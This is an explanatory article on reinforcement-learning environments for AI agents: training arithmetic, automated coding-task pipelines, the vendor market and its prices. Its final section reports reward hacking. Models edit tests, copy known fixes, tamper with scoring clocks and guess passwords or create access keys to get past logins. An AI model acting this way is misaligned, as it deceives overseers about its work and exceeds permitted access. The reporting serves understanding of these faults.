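# Scaling reinforcement learning environments for AI agents and the market that grew up in 2025

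## What is an RL environment, and why did labs want so many of them in 2025?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running a command or clicking a button, and the software and data that respond to them. A chess program's environment is the board and the rules, while a large language model's may be a folder of program code, a copy of a shopping website or a working spreadsheet.

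OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason by using RL on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. During 2025 the leading labs extended the method to longer software and office tasks. These tasks need far more elaborate environments than maths problems do, and dozens of small companies began building such environments to sell. The market rests on a bet that more environments will make models more capable.

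### One bug as a training environment

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) includes an example task from typedflow, a small open-source Python library. In December 2019 someone reported that the library's new syntax handled arguments wrongly, citing the "life" of its cache tables as an example. The developer replaced one line of code with two and added one line to the library's tests to check that the life of one cache table equals 1. That test fails on the old code and passes on the new.

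To make this usable for training, Badertdinov and colleagues put the unrepaired library into a container, which is a sealed-off copy of an operating system with the right version of Python and everything else the library depends on. The environment consists of the container and the commands the model may run in it. The task consists of an instruction, here the text of the bug report, and a grader that runs the tests once the model has finished. If the failing test now passes and nothing else has broken, the attempt gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Any change that satisfies the tests will do, even if it differs from the developer's two lines. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the report to submitting a change, and the task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that get a reward of 1.

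An environment like this one typically holds a single task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, found that a replica of an application can hold many. A working imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region, each with its own reference solution for the grader to compare against. The same is true of an imitation of Airbnb, where a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. Most of the labour in these replicas goes into building the application that many tasks share, whereas nearly all the labour in the typedflow case goes into one small problem.

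People in the industry use the word "environment" inconsistently. Some mean one container with one task, and others mean a collection of them. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly, for everything outside the agent, including the users and other agents it interacts with.

### What happens in a training step

Most openly published models learn through some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for its reasoning model R1. The big closed labs may use something else. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expected them to stay with in-house variants of an older algorithm called PPO. GRPO is still the best public guide to why a lab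 would care how difficult its tasks are.

Each training step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task, the current model produces a group of rollouts, which all start from the same instruction but differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each rollout. The algorithm then turns each score into an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group. It raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in the above-average rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the others. The next step starts from the updated weights. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 in total.

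For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts (rollouts) at a hard task, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and one receives a reward of 1 while the other 63 receive 0. The mean reward is 1/64, or about 0.0156, and the standard deviation is √(1/64 × 63/64), about 0.124. The successful rollout's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.0156)/0.124, about +7.9, and each failure's is −0.0156/0.124, about −0.13. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the success's advantage is equal in magnitude to those of the 63 failures combined.

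GRPO clips its updates, so the model picks up a new behaviour gradually. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calculates that with the common setting of 20%, a token that had a 1% chance can rise to 1.2%. A rare success probably has to recur over many steps before the model repeats it regularly.

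Now suppose that all 64 rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 64 succeed. The model therefore learns nothing from a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, however much compute the attempts use.

Between those extremes, whether the model can learn from a group depends on luck and the group's size. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that 64 rollouts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. The table gives the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure, which the model needs to learn from it.

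| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pass rates that builders aim for fit this arithmetic at the lower end. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder also wanted to avoid 0% because nobody can tell a very hard task from an impossible one unless a person has solved it blind. Another interviewee would include some tasks at 0%, alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the ones that look impossible become learnable after some training. At the upper end, interviewees put the cutoff for discarding a task at around 70%, probably because the model has little left to learn from it and the compute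 would do more good on something harder. The formula doesn't require this cutoff, since groups at 70% almost always contain both successes and failures.

Tasks of the wrong difficulty waste training compute. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks that were too easy for it. For 55% of the problems on average, every rollout succeeded. The model's average reward stayed flat, and the processors that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting for usable data. *DAPO* discards groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step, the last of several changes to the algorithm, raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Filtering keeps these groups from diluting the update, but it doesn't supply new tasks of the right difficulty. A lab that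 trains continuously needs a steady supply of them, because each improvement in the model makes some of its existing tasks too easy.

### Mass-producing coding tasks

Software tasks can come from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and its history. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to bug reports, from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted and that resolved a single report, changed 1 to 15 files, and added or altered tests, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote up to three candidate recipes for installing it, with a chance to correct errors. The model found a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

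The software ran each remaining pull request's tests without the developer's fix and then with it. It kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix and all of them passed with it. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original candidates.

A task that passes the rule has a solution, and its grader can tell the developer's solution from no solution at all. But the grader may still reject a different correct fix, or the bug report may not contain enough information for anyone to find one. Badertdinov and colleagues used human labels to train a model to detect these problems, with modest success. The model was 67% accurate on whether the tests were sound and 79% accurate on whether the report was clear, but always choosing the more common answer would have scored 80% on the same report-clarity examples.

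Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, get around the low yield by working in the opposite direction. They take a repository that already runs and break it. Their pipeline creates bugs in four ways:

- A language model either inserts an error into a function or rewrites the function from its description alone, which often goes wrong without anyone asking for a bug.
- A script makes mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator.
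- A language model undoes an old pull request in the current version of the code.
- The pipeline combines several of these bugs into one harder task.

It keeps a bug only if the bug breaks at least one existing test, as about half of the candidates did, and a language model writes the bug report. The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, including 2,277 from the data-analysis library pandas. Creating them cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time, but the money covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. All tasks from a repository share one environment, so the collection fits in 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate container for each task would have taken 50 to 150 terabytes.

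Production has grown a great deal since. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) extended the mining method from Python to 20 programming languages and released 32,079 tasks with ready-made containers, plus more than 120,000 with installation instructions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 environments in 12 languages and improvements to the automatic builder that raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses earlier versions of its model to set up and check the environments for later ones.

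The largest collection comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered 33.3 million pull requests to about a million and built 807,693 environments. They also found a flaw in the before-and-after rule. A grader that only searches the source files for the text of the fix will fail before the fix and pass after it, without running the program. Their pipeline uses a language model to inspect each grader and reject any that do this.

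These totals are hard to compare because Chen and Zhang's team count one environment per pull request, while Yang and colleagues count one per repository. Counted by repository, the Qwen collection has about 52,000 environments and SWE-smith has 128. A claim that some number of environments helped a model can therefore mean very different things depending on how they were counted.

### SemiAnalysis's argument of June 2025

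SWE-smith and the first SWE-rebench were already out when Patel and AJ published their article on 8 June 2025. They wrote that RL had made models better at reasoning, using tools and doing real software work, yet labs were spending little on it compared with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. Since a little spending had already brought large gains, they argued, more spending should bring further gains. The obstacles they identified included hardware, the difficulty of writing reward functions, and the difficulty of building environments that are fast, stable and hard to cheat.

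The first premise has decent support. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in a follow-up, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement had to come from what happened after pre-training. RL training need not have delivered all of it directly. The essay *How Well Does RL Scale* separates two effects in the early reasoning models. RL made the model somewhat better at a given length of answer, and it taught the model to use much longer chains of thought well, around 30 times longer in the essay's example. The longer thinking accounted for most of the gain. RL had added only about 1% to the cost of training these models, but getting the headline performance means paying for the extra thinking at every use. On this reading, the cheap early gains are a poor guide to what ten or a hundred times more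 RL would bring.

Another, less hopeful explanation of why so little money went into RL is that it yields little information for the computation it uses. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counts the information in a pass/fail grade. At a 50% pass rate, a grade carries one bit, so if an attempt at a long task takes more than a million tokens, the model receives less than one bit per million tokens generated. Pre-training yields something like a million times as much information for the same amount of computation. At the 2% pass rate that some builders accept, a grade carries only about 0.14 bits. The token count is a guess, and a bit about whether a long job succeeded may well be more useful than a bit about the next word of a web page. Still, the calculation shows why labs can't expect RL on long tasks to return as much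 as pre-training does for the same budget.

Labs have put more compute into reinforcement learning anyway, so the premise that they use little is out of date. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel still put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen at around 5% of its pre-training compute. But the agency Digital Applied reports, second-hand, that Cursor used more compute on post-training for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model.

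The June article used Qwen to illustrate the supply problem. One stage of RL for a Qwen model needed fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and together they had to cover a broad range of subjects. Finding such questions took heavy filtering and repeated test runs, and labs were recruiting people with science doctorates to write more. Kourabi and Patel later argued that people must construct most RL tasks from scratch, because RL has no body of material equivalent to the internet, which pre-training could draw on. That now looks too strong for bug fixing, since GitHub has turned out to provide something close to such a body of material. But no comparable archive exists for expense reports or customer records, with a starting point, a finished result and a ready-made test for each job.

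Patel and AJ expected labs to end up running RL in hundreds of specialised domains. The idea that agents need varied training is older than language models. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained small game-playing agents on 16 computer-generated games. The agents needed as many as 10,000 different levels of a game before they did as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones.

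The more unusual argument in the June article is for spending on "environment compute". RL budgets go mostly to the processors that generate rollouts and update the model, while the environment usually runs on ordinary servers without AI chips. Patel and AJ saw "huge potential" in giving environments much more computing power. A single environment might use tens or hundreds of processors to be highly realistic and difficult to cheat. They reasoned that a more faithful simulation gives a cleaner reward, which makes every rollout more valuable. Later environments might simulate physical places and equipment on graphics chips, which have rendering hardware that the main AI chips lack. Patel and AJ offered no measurements to support these ideas, but they correctly predicted that reliable environments would be in extreme demand and that startups would form to supply them.

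According to the article, "Quality matters more than quantity" in environments, because models optimise for exactly what their training data rewards. SWE-smith provides some weak evidence for this. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each type of bug, using equal numbers of successful solutions. The model trained on bugs made by undoing pull requests, the rarest type with 2,344 tasks, solved 9.2% of a standard test set. The one trained on bugs that a language model had inserted on request, the most common type with 17,887 tasks, solved 5.7%. The evidence is only suggestive because the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way and the models were trained by imitating a stronger model, not by RL. Buyers made a similar point to Barber and Denain about website replicas. One lab researcher said there are good reasons to train on clones, but most builders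 "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful".

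## Who sells environments, and what do labs pay for them?

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies that existed to sell RL environments. Almost all were seed-stage startups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They compete with much larger data-labelling firms, with free public collections and with the labs' own staff.

### Four kinds of supplier

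The startups tend to specialise. Mechanize sells software engineering tasks, and Fleet builds copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields like accounting and customer support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, including their codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

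Halluminate, a nine-person company that covers finance, is an example of how far environments have moved on from copied websites. In August 2026 it released a benchmark of 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one task in which the agent must mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions without altering provisions that should stay the same. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Halluminate builds its training environments around models' failures on tasks like these.

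Data-labelling firms such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI have also moved into environments. They used to supply people to label data, and now they also supply professionals to write tasks and scoring guides. Their main advantage, one founder told Barber and Denain, is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than a lab can hire. Surge has more than a million labellers and experts and has never taken outside investment, according to Contrary Research. The Neuron's *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (2026) puts its revenue at $1.2 billion. Turing has built more than 1,000 environments, including clones of Airbnb and the customer-support system Zendesk, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*.

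Scale AI was one of the largest of these firms until Meta invested about $14 billion in it in 2025. Kourabi and Patel say other labs then mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most. Scale reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

Prime Intellect gives environments away through its Environments Hub, a public collection of open-source environments, and pays bounties for ones it wants, such as AI research tasks and questions drawn from textbooks. This makes sense because the company also helps customers train their own agents, a business its founders discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

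Finally, labs build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab that builds its own avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. Its staff are also the experts in some subjects, especially AI research. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't need replicas of them. Other labs have partnered with software makers, as Anthropic has with the biology software company Benchling, though outsiders don't know how much environment-building these partnerships involve.

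### How three labs buy

Kourabi and Patel describe quite different buying habits at the three leading labs. They present much of this as what they "believe" or "think", presumably from industry contacts, so it deserves some caution.

Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer, offering an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen environment companies, and they suspect it wants many competing vendors so that environments become a commodity and prices fall. Investors who fund those vendors also end up subsidising Anthropic's supply. Managing so many suppliers is difficult, so Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with them and requires most to use particular software frameworks.

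OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. It bought hundreds of "UI gyms", replicas of websites or applications, to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for the user. It is also building an in-house team to recruit and manage human experts, which would reduce its dependence on Surge and Mercor. Individual researchers and teams at Google DeepMind drive its purchases, which are mostly coding and computer-use environments.

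Chinese labs also buy data from American companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That total covers all kinds of data and doesn't list environments separately.

### Prices

| What the lab buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
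| Replica of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| A single task | mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees of Barber and Denain |
| A vendor contract | often six to seven figures per quarter | Interviewees of Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders interviewed by Barber and Denain |

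Barber and Denain's figures come from only 18 people, nine who spoke to them on calls and nine who replied in writing. Many of the 18 sell environments, so they know prices first-hand but also have a reason to quote high ones. The price range for tasks is the best supported, because a researcher at a newer AI lab confirmed what the sellers said.

The premium for exclusivity makes sense because there are so few customers. A vendor earns about as much from one exclusive deal as from selling the same environment to four or five labs, and the US has only about five big closed-model labs.

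Prices in China are harder to compare because the reports describe a different product. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, cites industry insiders who say a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete recording of a workplace task for around 10,000. Labs in China now calculate the return on what they buy, run training experiments with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor.

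### How much do labs spend?

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. This doesn't show that Anthropic budgeted or spent that much. ForkLog's retelling changed the figure from a minimum to a maximum, saying Anthropic "may allocate up to $1 billion". ForkLog adds that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and environments together, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

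*RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gave a much lower estimate a few months later. It put Anthropic's spending on environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year and still called Anthropic the largest buyer. The estimate covers only outside vendors of coding and computer-use environments, not Anthropic's own staff or vendors in other fields, so it doesn't directly contradict the billion-dollar figure. Wing VC expected spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave Anthropic under $500 million in those categories.

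Wing VC has a stake in this market because it led Bespoke Labs' first large funding round, the Series A. But an investor in environment companies has more reason to exaggerate their sales than to understate them, so the low figure is probably an honest guess.

It may have gone out of date quickly. The Information reported in April 2026 that Fleet's annualised revenue had risen from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million. Fleet calculates this by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so it had taken in about $15 million that quarter. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that its annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures, which would be around $50 million.

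The highest estimate comes from a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded on 15 July 2026. The analysts put the leading labs' combined budgets for the year at well over $10 billion, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The summary describes this money as budgets for RL environment data in one passage and simply as data budgets in another. The broader description seems more likely to be right, because it's hard to find $10 billion for environments alone in the vendors' sales.

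Mercor provides the best check on lab spending, because journalists have seen its accounts. The Information reported that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, coming from AI model makers for every kind of data work. Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Since Mercor is one of the biggest suppliers, its revenue suggests that all the labs together probably spent between several hundred million and a few billion dollars on outside environments in 2026. That range is only a rough inference, because nobody has published what any lab paid.

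Labs spend far more on compute than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. A billion dollars for environments would have equaled about a quarter of that, and Wing VC's figure of tens of millions around 1%. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

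The essay *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* makes a narrower comparison, between the cost of human data and the marginal cost of compute for post-training. A lab's research budget also pays for pre-training and many experiments, so data can cost more than post-training compute and still be a small part of the budget.

### Should a task cost thousands of dollars?

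The founders of Mechanize think labs have been paying too little per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from what it costs to train on a task:

$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \times 64 \text{ rollouts} \times 5 \text{ runs} = \$2{,}400$$

A single rollout costs $7.50 at $15 per million output tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480, and a lab reuses the task in perhaps five research and production runs. Erdil and colleagues treat xAI's price as the true cost of the compute, because a lab that uses its processors for training can't sell the same processing time to customers.

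On this argument, a lab that spends $2,400 running a task has little reason to save money by buying a bad one for $100. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and move away from cheap, automatically generated tasks. Mechanize sells expensive, hand-built tasks, so the prediction also promoted its business.

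The $2,400 was a forecast for a year ahead, though Barber and Denain quote it as what labs spend now. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing rollouts of about 100,000 tokens and assumed that rollouts would become five times as long within a year. At 100,000 tokens the formula gives $480, so they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. They took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports 16. The forecast falls to $600 with 16 rollouts and rises to $4,800 with 128, a number some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned.

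Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised other objections in the comments under his post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Companies charge customers more than the compute costs them, and Greenblatt thought this could easily inflate the estimate by a factor of three. Correcting for that alone would lower the estimate from $2,400 to $800. Analysts on the SemiAnalysis podcast put Anthropic's margin on these sales at 85% or more, which would lower the estimate to $360 or less. But if a lab is short of processors and has customers waiting, each hour of training uses capacity it could have sold, so the full price is the right measure.

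Greenblatt also expected shorter rollouts, since labs train on many small tasks as well as long ones. For a hard software task, he estimated $10 to $1,000 per training run, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to a dollar each. He expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they have an established way to buy more compute, while skilled task-building is hard to expand quickly. He agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thought its estimate of average spending per environment was too high by "maybe 10x or more".

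Later prices support Mechanize's position at the top of the market. In early 2026 most tasks still cost $200 to $2,000, but by July, according to the podcast, labs were paying more than $10,000 for the best coding tasks. Mechanize's own costs also support it. SemiAnalysis reports that the company pays engineers over $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week. That is about $8,000 in pay per task, so Mechanize could hardly stay in business selling them for a few hundred dollars.

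This evidence doesn't establish the average price, which is what Greenblatt disputed. It fits his view that labs paying so much for some high-quality environments is more plausible than their paying it for typical ones. Labs also still use cheap tasks. Alibaba, for example, has a collection of more than 800,000 automatically built environments.

### The deals of 2026

Investors have treated the demand as real. Deeptune, which simulates workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Four months later it agreed to sell itself to Mercor, whose chief executive, Brendan Foody, already had a personal stake in it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deeptune raises $43M to accelerate AI learning through virtual training gyms* (2026). Mercor mainly supplies people, and the purchase gives it a team that builds the software they work in.

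Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in funding in July, including an earlier seed round. Halluminate announced $30 million on 1 October, and Plato announced $16 million on 28 October. In April, Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, more than seven times its seed-stage valuation. Huxiu relays reports that Mercor was discussing new funding in August at a valuation of $20 billion, and that UniPat, a Chinese company less than a year old, was discussing a round of about $300 million in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

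Some of the sellers' funding comes from people who work for their customers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Bespoke Labs, and Wu says researchers from the same three companies invested in Halluminate. These investors should know better than most whether environments are useful, and they may have some influence over which ones their employers buy.

### Will the business last?

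Models stop learning from an environment once they master its tasks, so vendors have to keep making new ones. The old ones may still have some value for labs. Kourabi and Patel note that labs reuse UI gyms for later models and feed recordings of past attempts into other stages of training. The lab owes the vendor nothing more for this reuse.

Vendors also have few customers, and those customers have other options. Hornstein points out in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor depends on model makers and is at risk if one of them switches to a rival. Scale quickly lost customers this way after the Meta deal. OpenAI is building its own team partly to avoid paying vendors' margins. If Anthropic succeeds in turning environments into a commodity, even vendors that keep its business will earn less from it.

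Wu is more hopeful about environments becoming too easy as models improve. He estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models, through longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files. He calls this the "Moore's law of environments", after the long-running doubling of transistor counts on chips. On this view, labs buy new environments for each generation of models, and a company that specialises in finance gets better at supplying them. Halluminate says it is already profitable and that four of the top five closed-model US labs are paying customers.

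The doubling time is one chief executive's estimate, given while announcing a funding round. Still, demand for harder tasks will probably continue for as long as labs train this way, though it is much less certain that outside vendors will meet it. If complexity doubles every six to eight months, environments become roughly three to four times as complex each year. If the labour needed to build them grows at the same rate, vendors will have to charge several times more per environment or get AI models to do more of the building. Automation would keep vendors' costs down, but it would also make it easier for labs to build environments themselves, with stronger models than they sell to anyone else.

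## How do models exploit flawed environments, and what do builders do about it?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the environment or grader, without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. Even an obscure flaw can matter, because a model may find it in thousands of attempts.

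### Three kinds of fault

A grader may reward wrong work. In an example from Patel and AJ, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down and collected the reward without stacking anything. In coding, an outside evaluator found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test files so that every test passed, instead of fixing the program.

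A patch can also pass the tests without cheating and still not be good enough. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the testing organisation METR paid open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub bugs. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests. They may have rejected some for untidy code and others for broken code, but a grader that only runs the tests rewards both.

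A grader may also reject correct work. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found that 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that its o3 model didn't solve reliably, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. If all the other problems were sound, the share would be about 16%. Epoch AI has called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low".

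This fault wastes compute and can also teach a model to cheat. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes training the open model Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems that each had an off-by-one error in one test. Correct programs failed that test, so the model could earn a reward only by cheating.

Finally, an environment may leak the answer. Environments built from GitHub bugs are especially prone to this because developers have already fixed the bugs, and the fixes may be on the web or in the later history stored with the code. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind. The model found the fix online and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and searched the stored history for the fix in 9%.

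According to the audit, 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. When Jain's team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so Opus could apparently have solved most of the bugs whose fixes it copied. Training in an environment that exposes the answers would therefore reward looking them up even on tasks the model could solve itself.

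### Why training makes a small flaw worse

Suppose a model solves a task legitimately in 2% of rollouts and exploits the grader in another 1%. The grader gives both the same reward, so a third of the rewarded rollouts are exploits, and GRPO reinforces both kinds equally. If the task is harder and the model solves it legitimately in only 0.2% of rollouts, while the exploit rate stays at 1%, five in six rewarded rollouts are exploits. A group of 64 rollouts then has a 47% chance of containing at least one exploit, but only a 12% chance of containing a legitimate solution.

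If training raised exploits and honest solutions in proportion until every rollout earned a reward, exploits would grow from 1% of rollouts to 33% in the first case and 83% in the second. The real share could be higher, because one trick may work on many tasks and success on each of them reinforces it, while honest solutions differ more from task to task.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap experiment on how difficulty affects reward hacking. Researchers trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write short texts following a list of rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. They added a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which was unrelated to the task, and varied how the reward counted the rules.

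| What earned the honest reward | Honest score during training | Steps until half the texts had the bonus word |
|---|---|---|
| Following every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Following the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

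Hacking took over soonest when the honest reward was out of reach, which fits the arithmetic above. It also spread quickly when the rules were so easy that every text got full marks for them, because only the bonus then separated one text from another. This second effect probably doesn't apply to pass/fail tests, where an exploit earns no more than an honest solution. It matters more for graders that add up points from a scoring guide, where a model can gain extra points for something irrelevant.

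The experiment also suggests that rare exploits aren't safe to ignore. In stories about an ancient forest, the word "Tuesday" appeared 0.16% of the time before training. After 100 training steps with a bonus for using it, the word appeared 47.7% of the time, and the rate was still rising. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and passed 50% in 18 steps. These timings come from a tiny model and a planted word, so they are weak evidence of how fast a frontier model would pick up a real exploit.

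### How often do models cheat?

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the right answer is 2. They told the models to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any test that was wrong.

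GPT-5 still passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks, including a value that counts as equal to any text, which let it pass two tests that required different answers.

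Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating on a hard task takes some understanding of the code. This doesn't contradict the Prime Intellect result, because Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, while Prime Intellect looked at how a habit develops in training. The tasks had no honest way to pass, so the high cheating rates can't be used to estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work.

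Models also cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that o3 and other frontier models cheated on research-engineering tasks, in some cases by altering the clock function used for scoring. BlueDot Impact reran one of these tasks, in which the model must make a training script run faster while producing essentially the same weights. A model can get a very fast time by copying finished weights instead of training.

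Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports how often the model cheated during actual training. An AI judge looked for episodes in which the model sought answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large family of coding environments, the new model's cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, and the judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model on the environments that the newest models had in common. The success rate seems to be low more because the environments block cheating than because the models don't try it.

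Anthropic's computer-use environments, where the model operates a graphical desktop, were worse. Some opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and rewarded attempts that guessed common passwords or created new access keys. This behavior carried over to environments without the flaw, where every Claude model tested looked for a way past the login in every attempt. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half encouraged or allowed hacking, and withdrew those until it could improve them.

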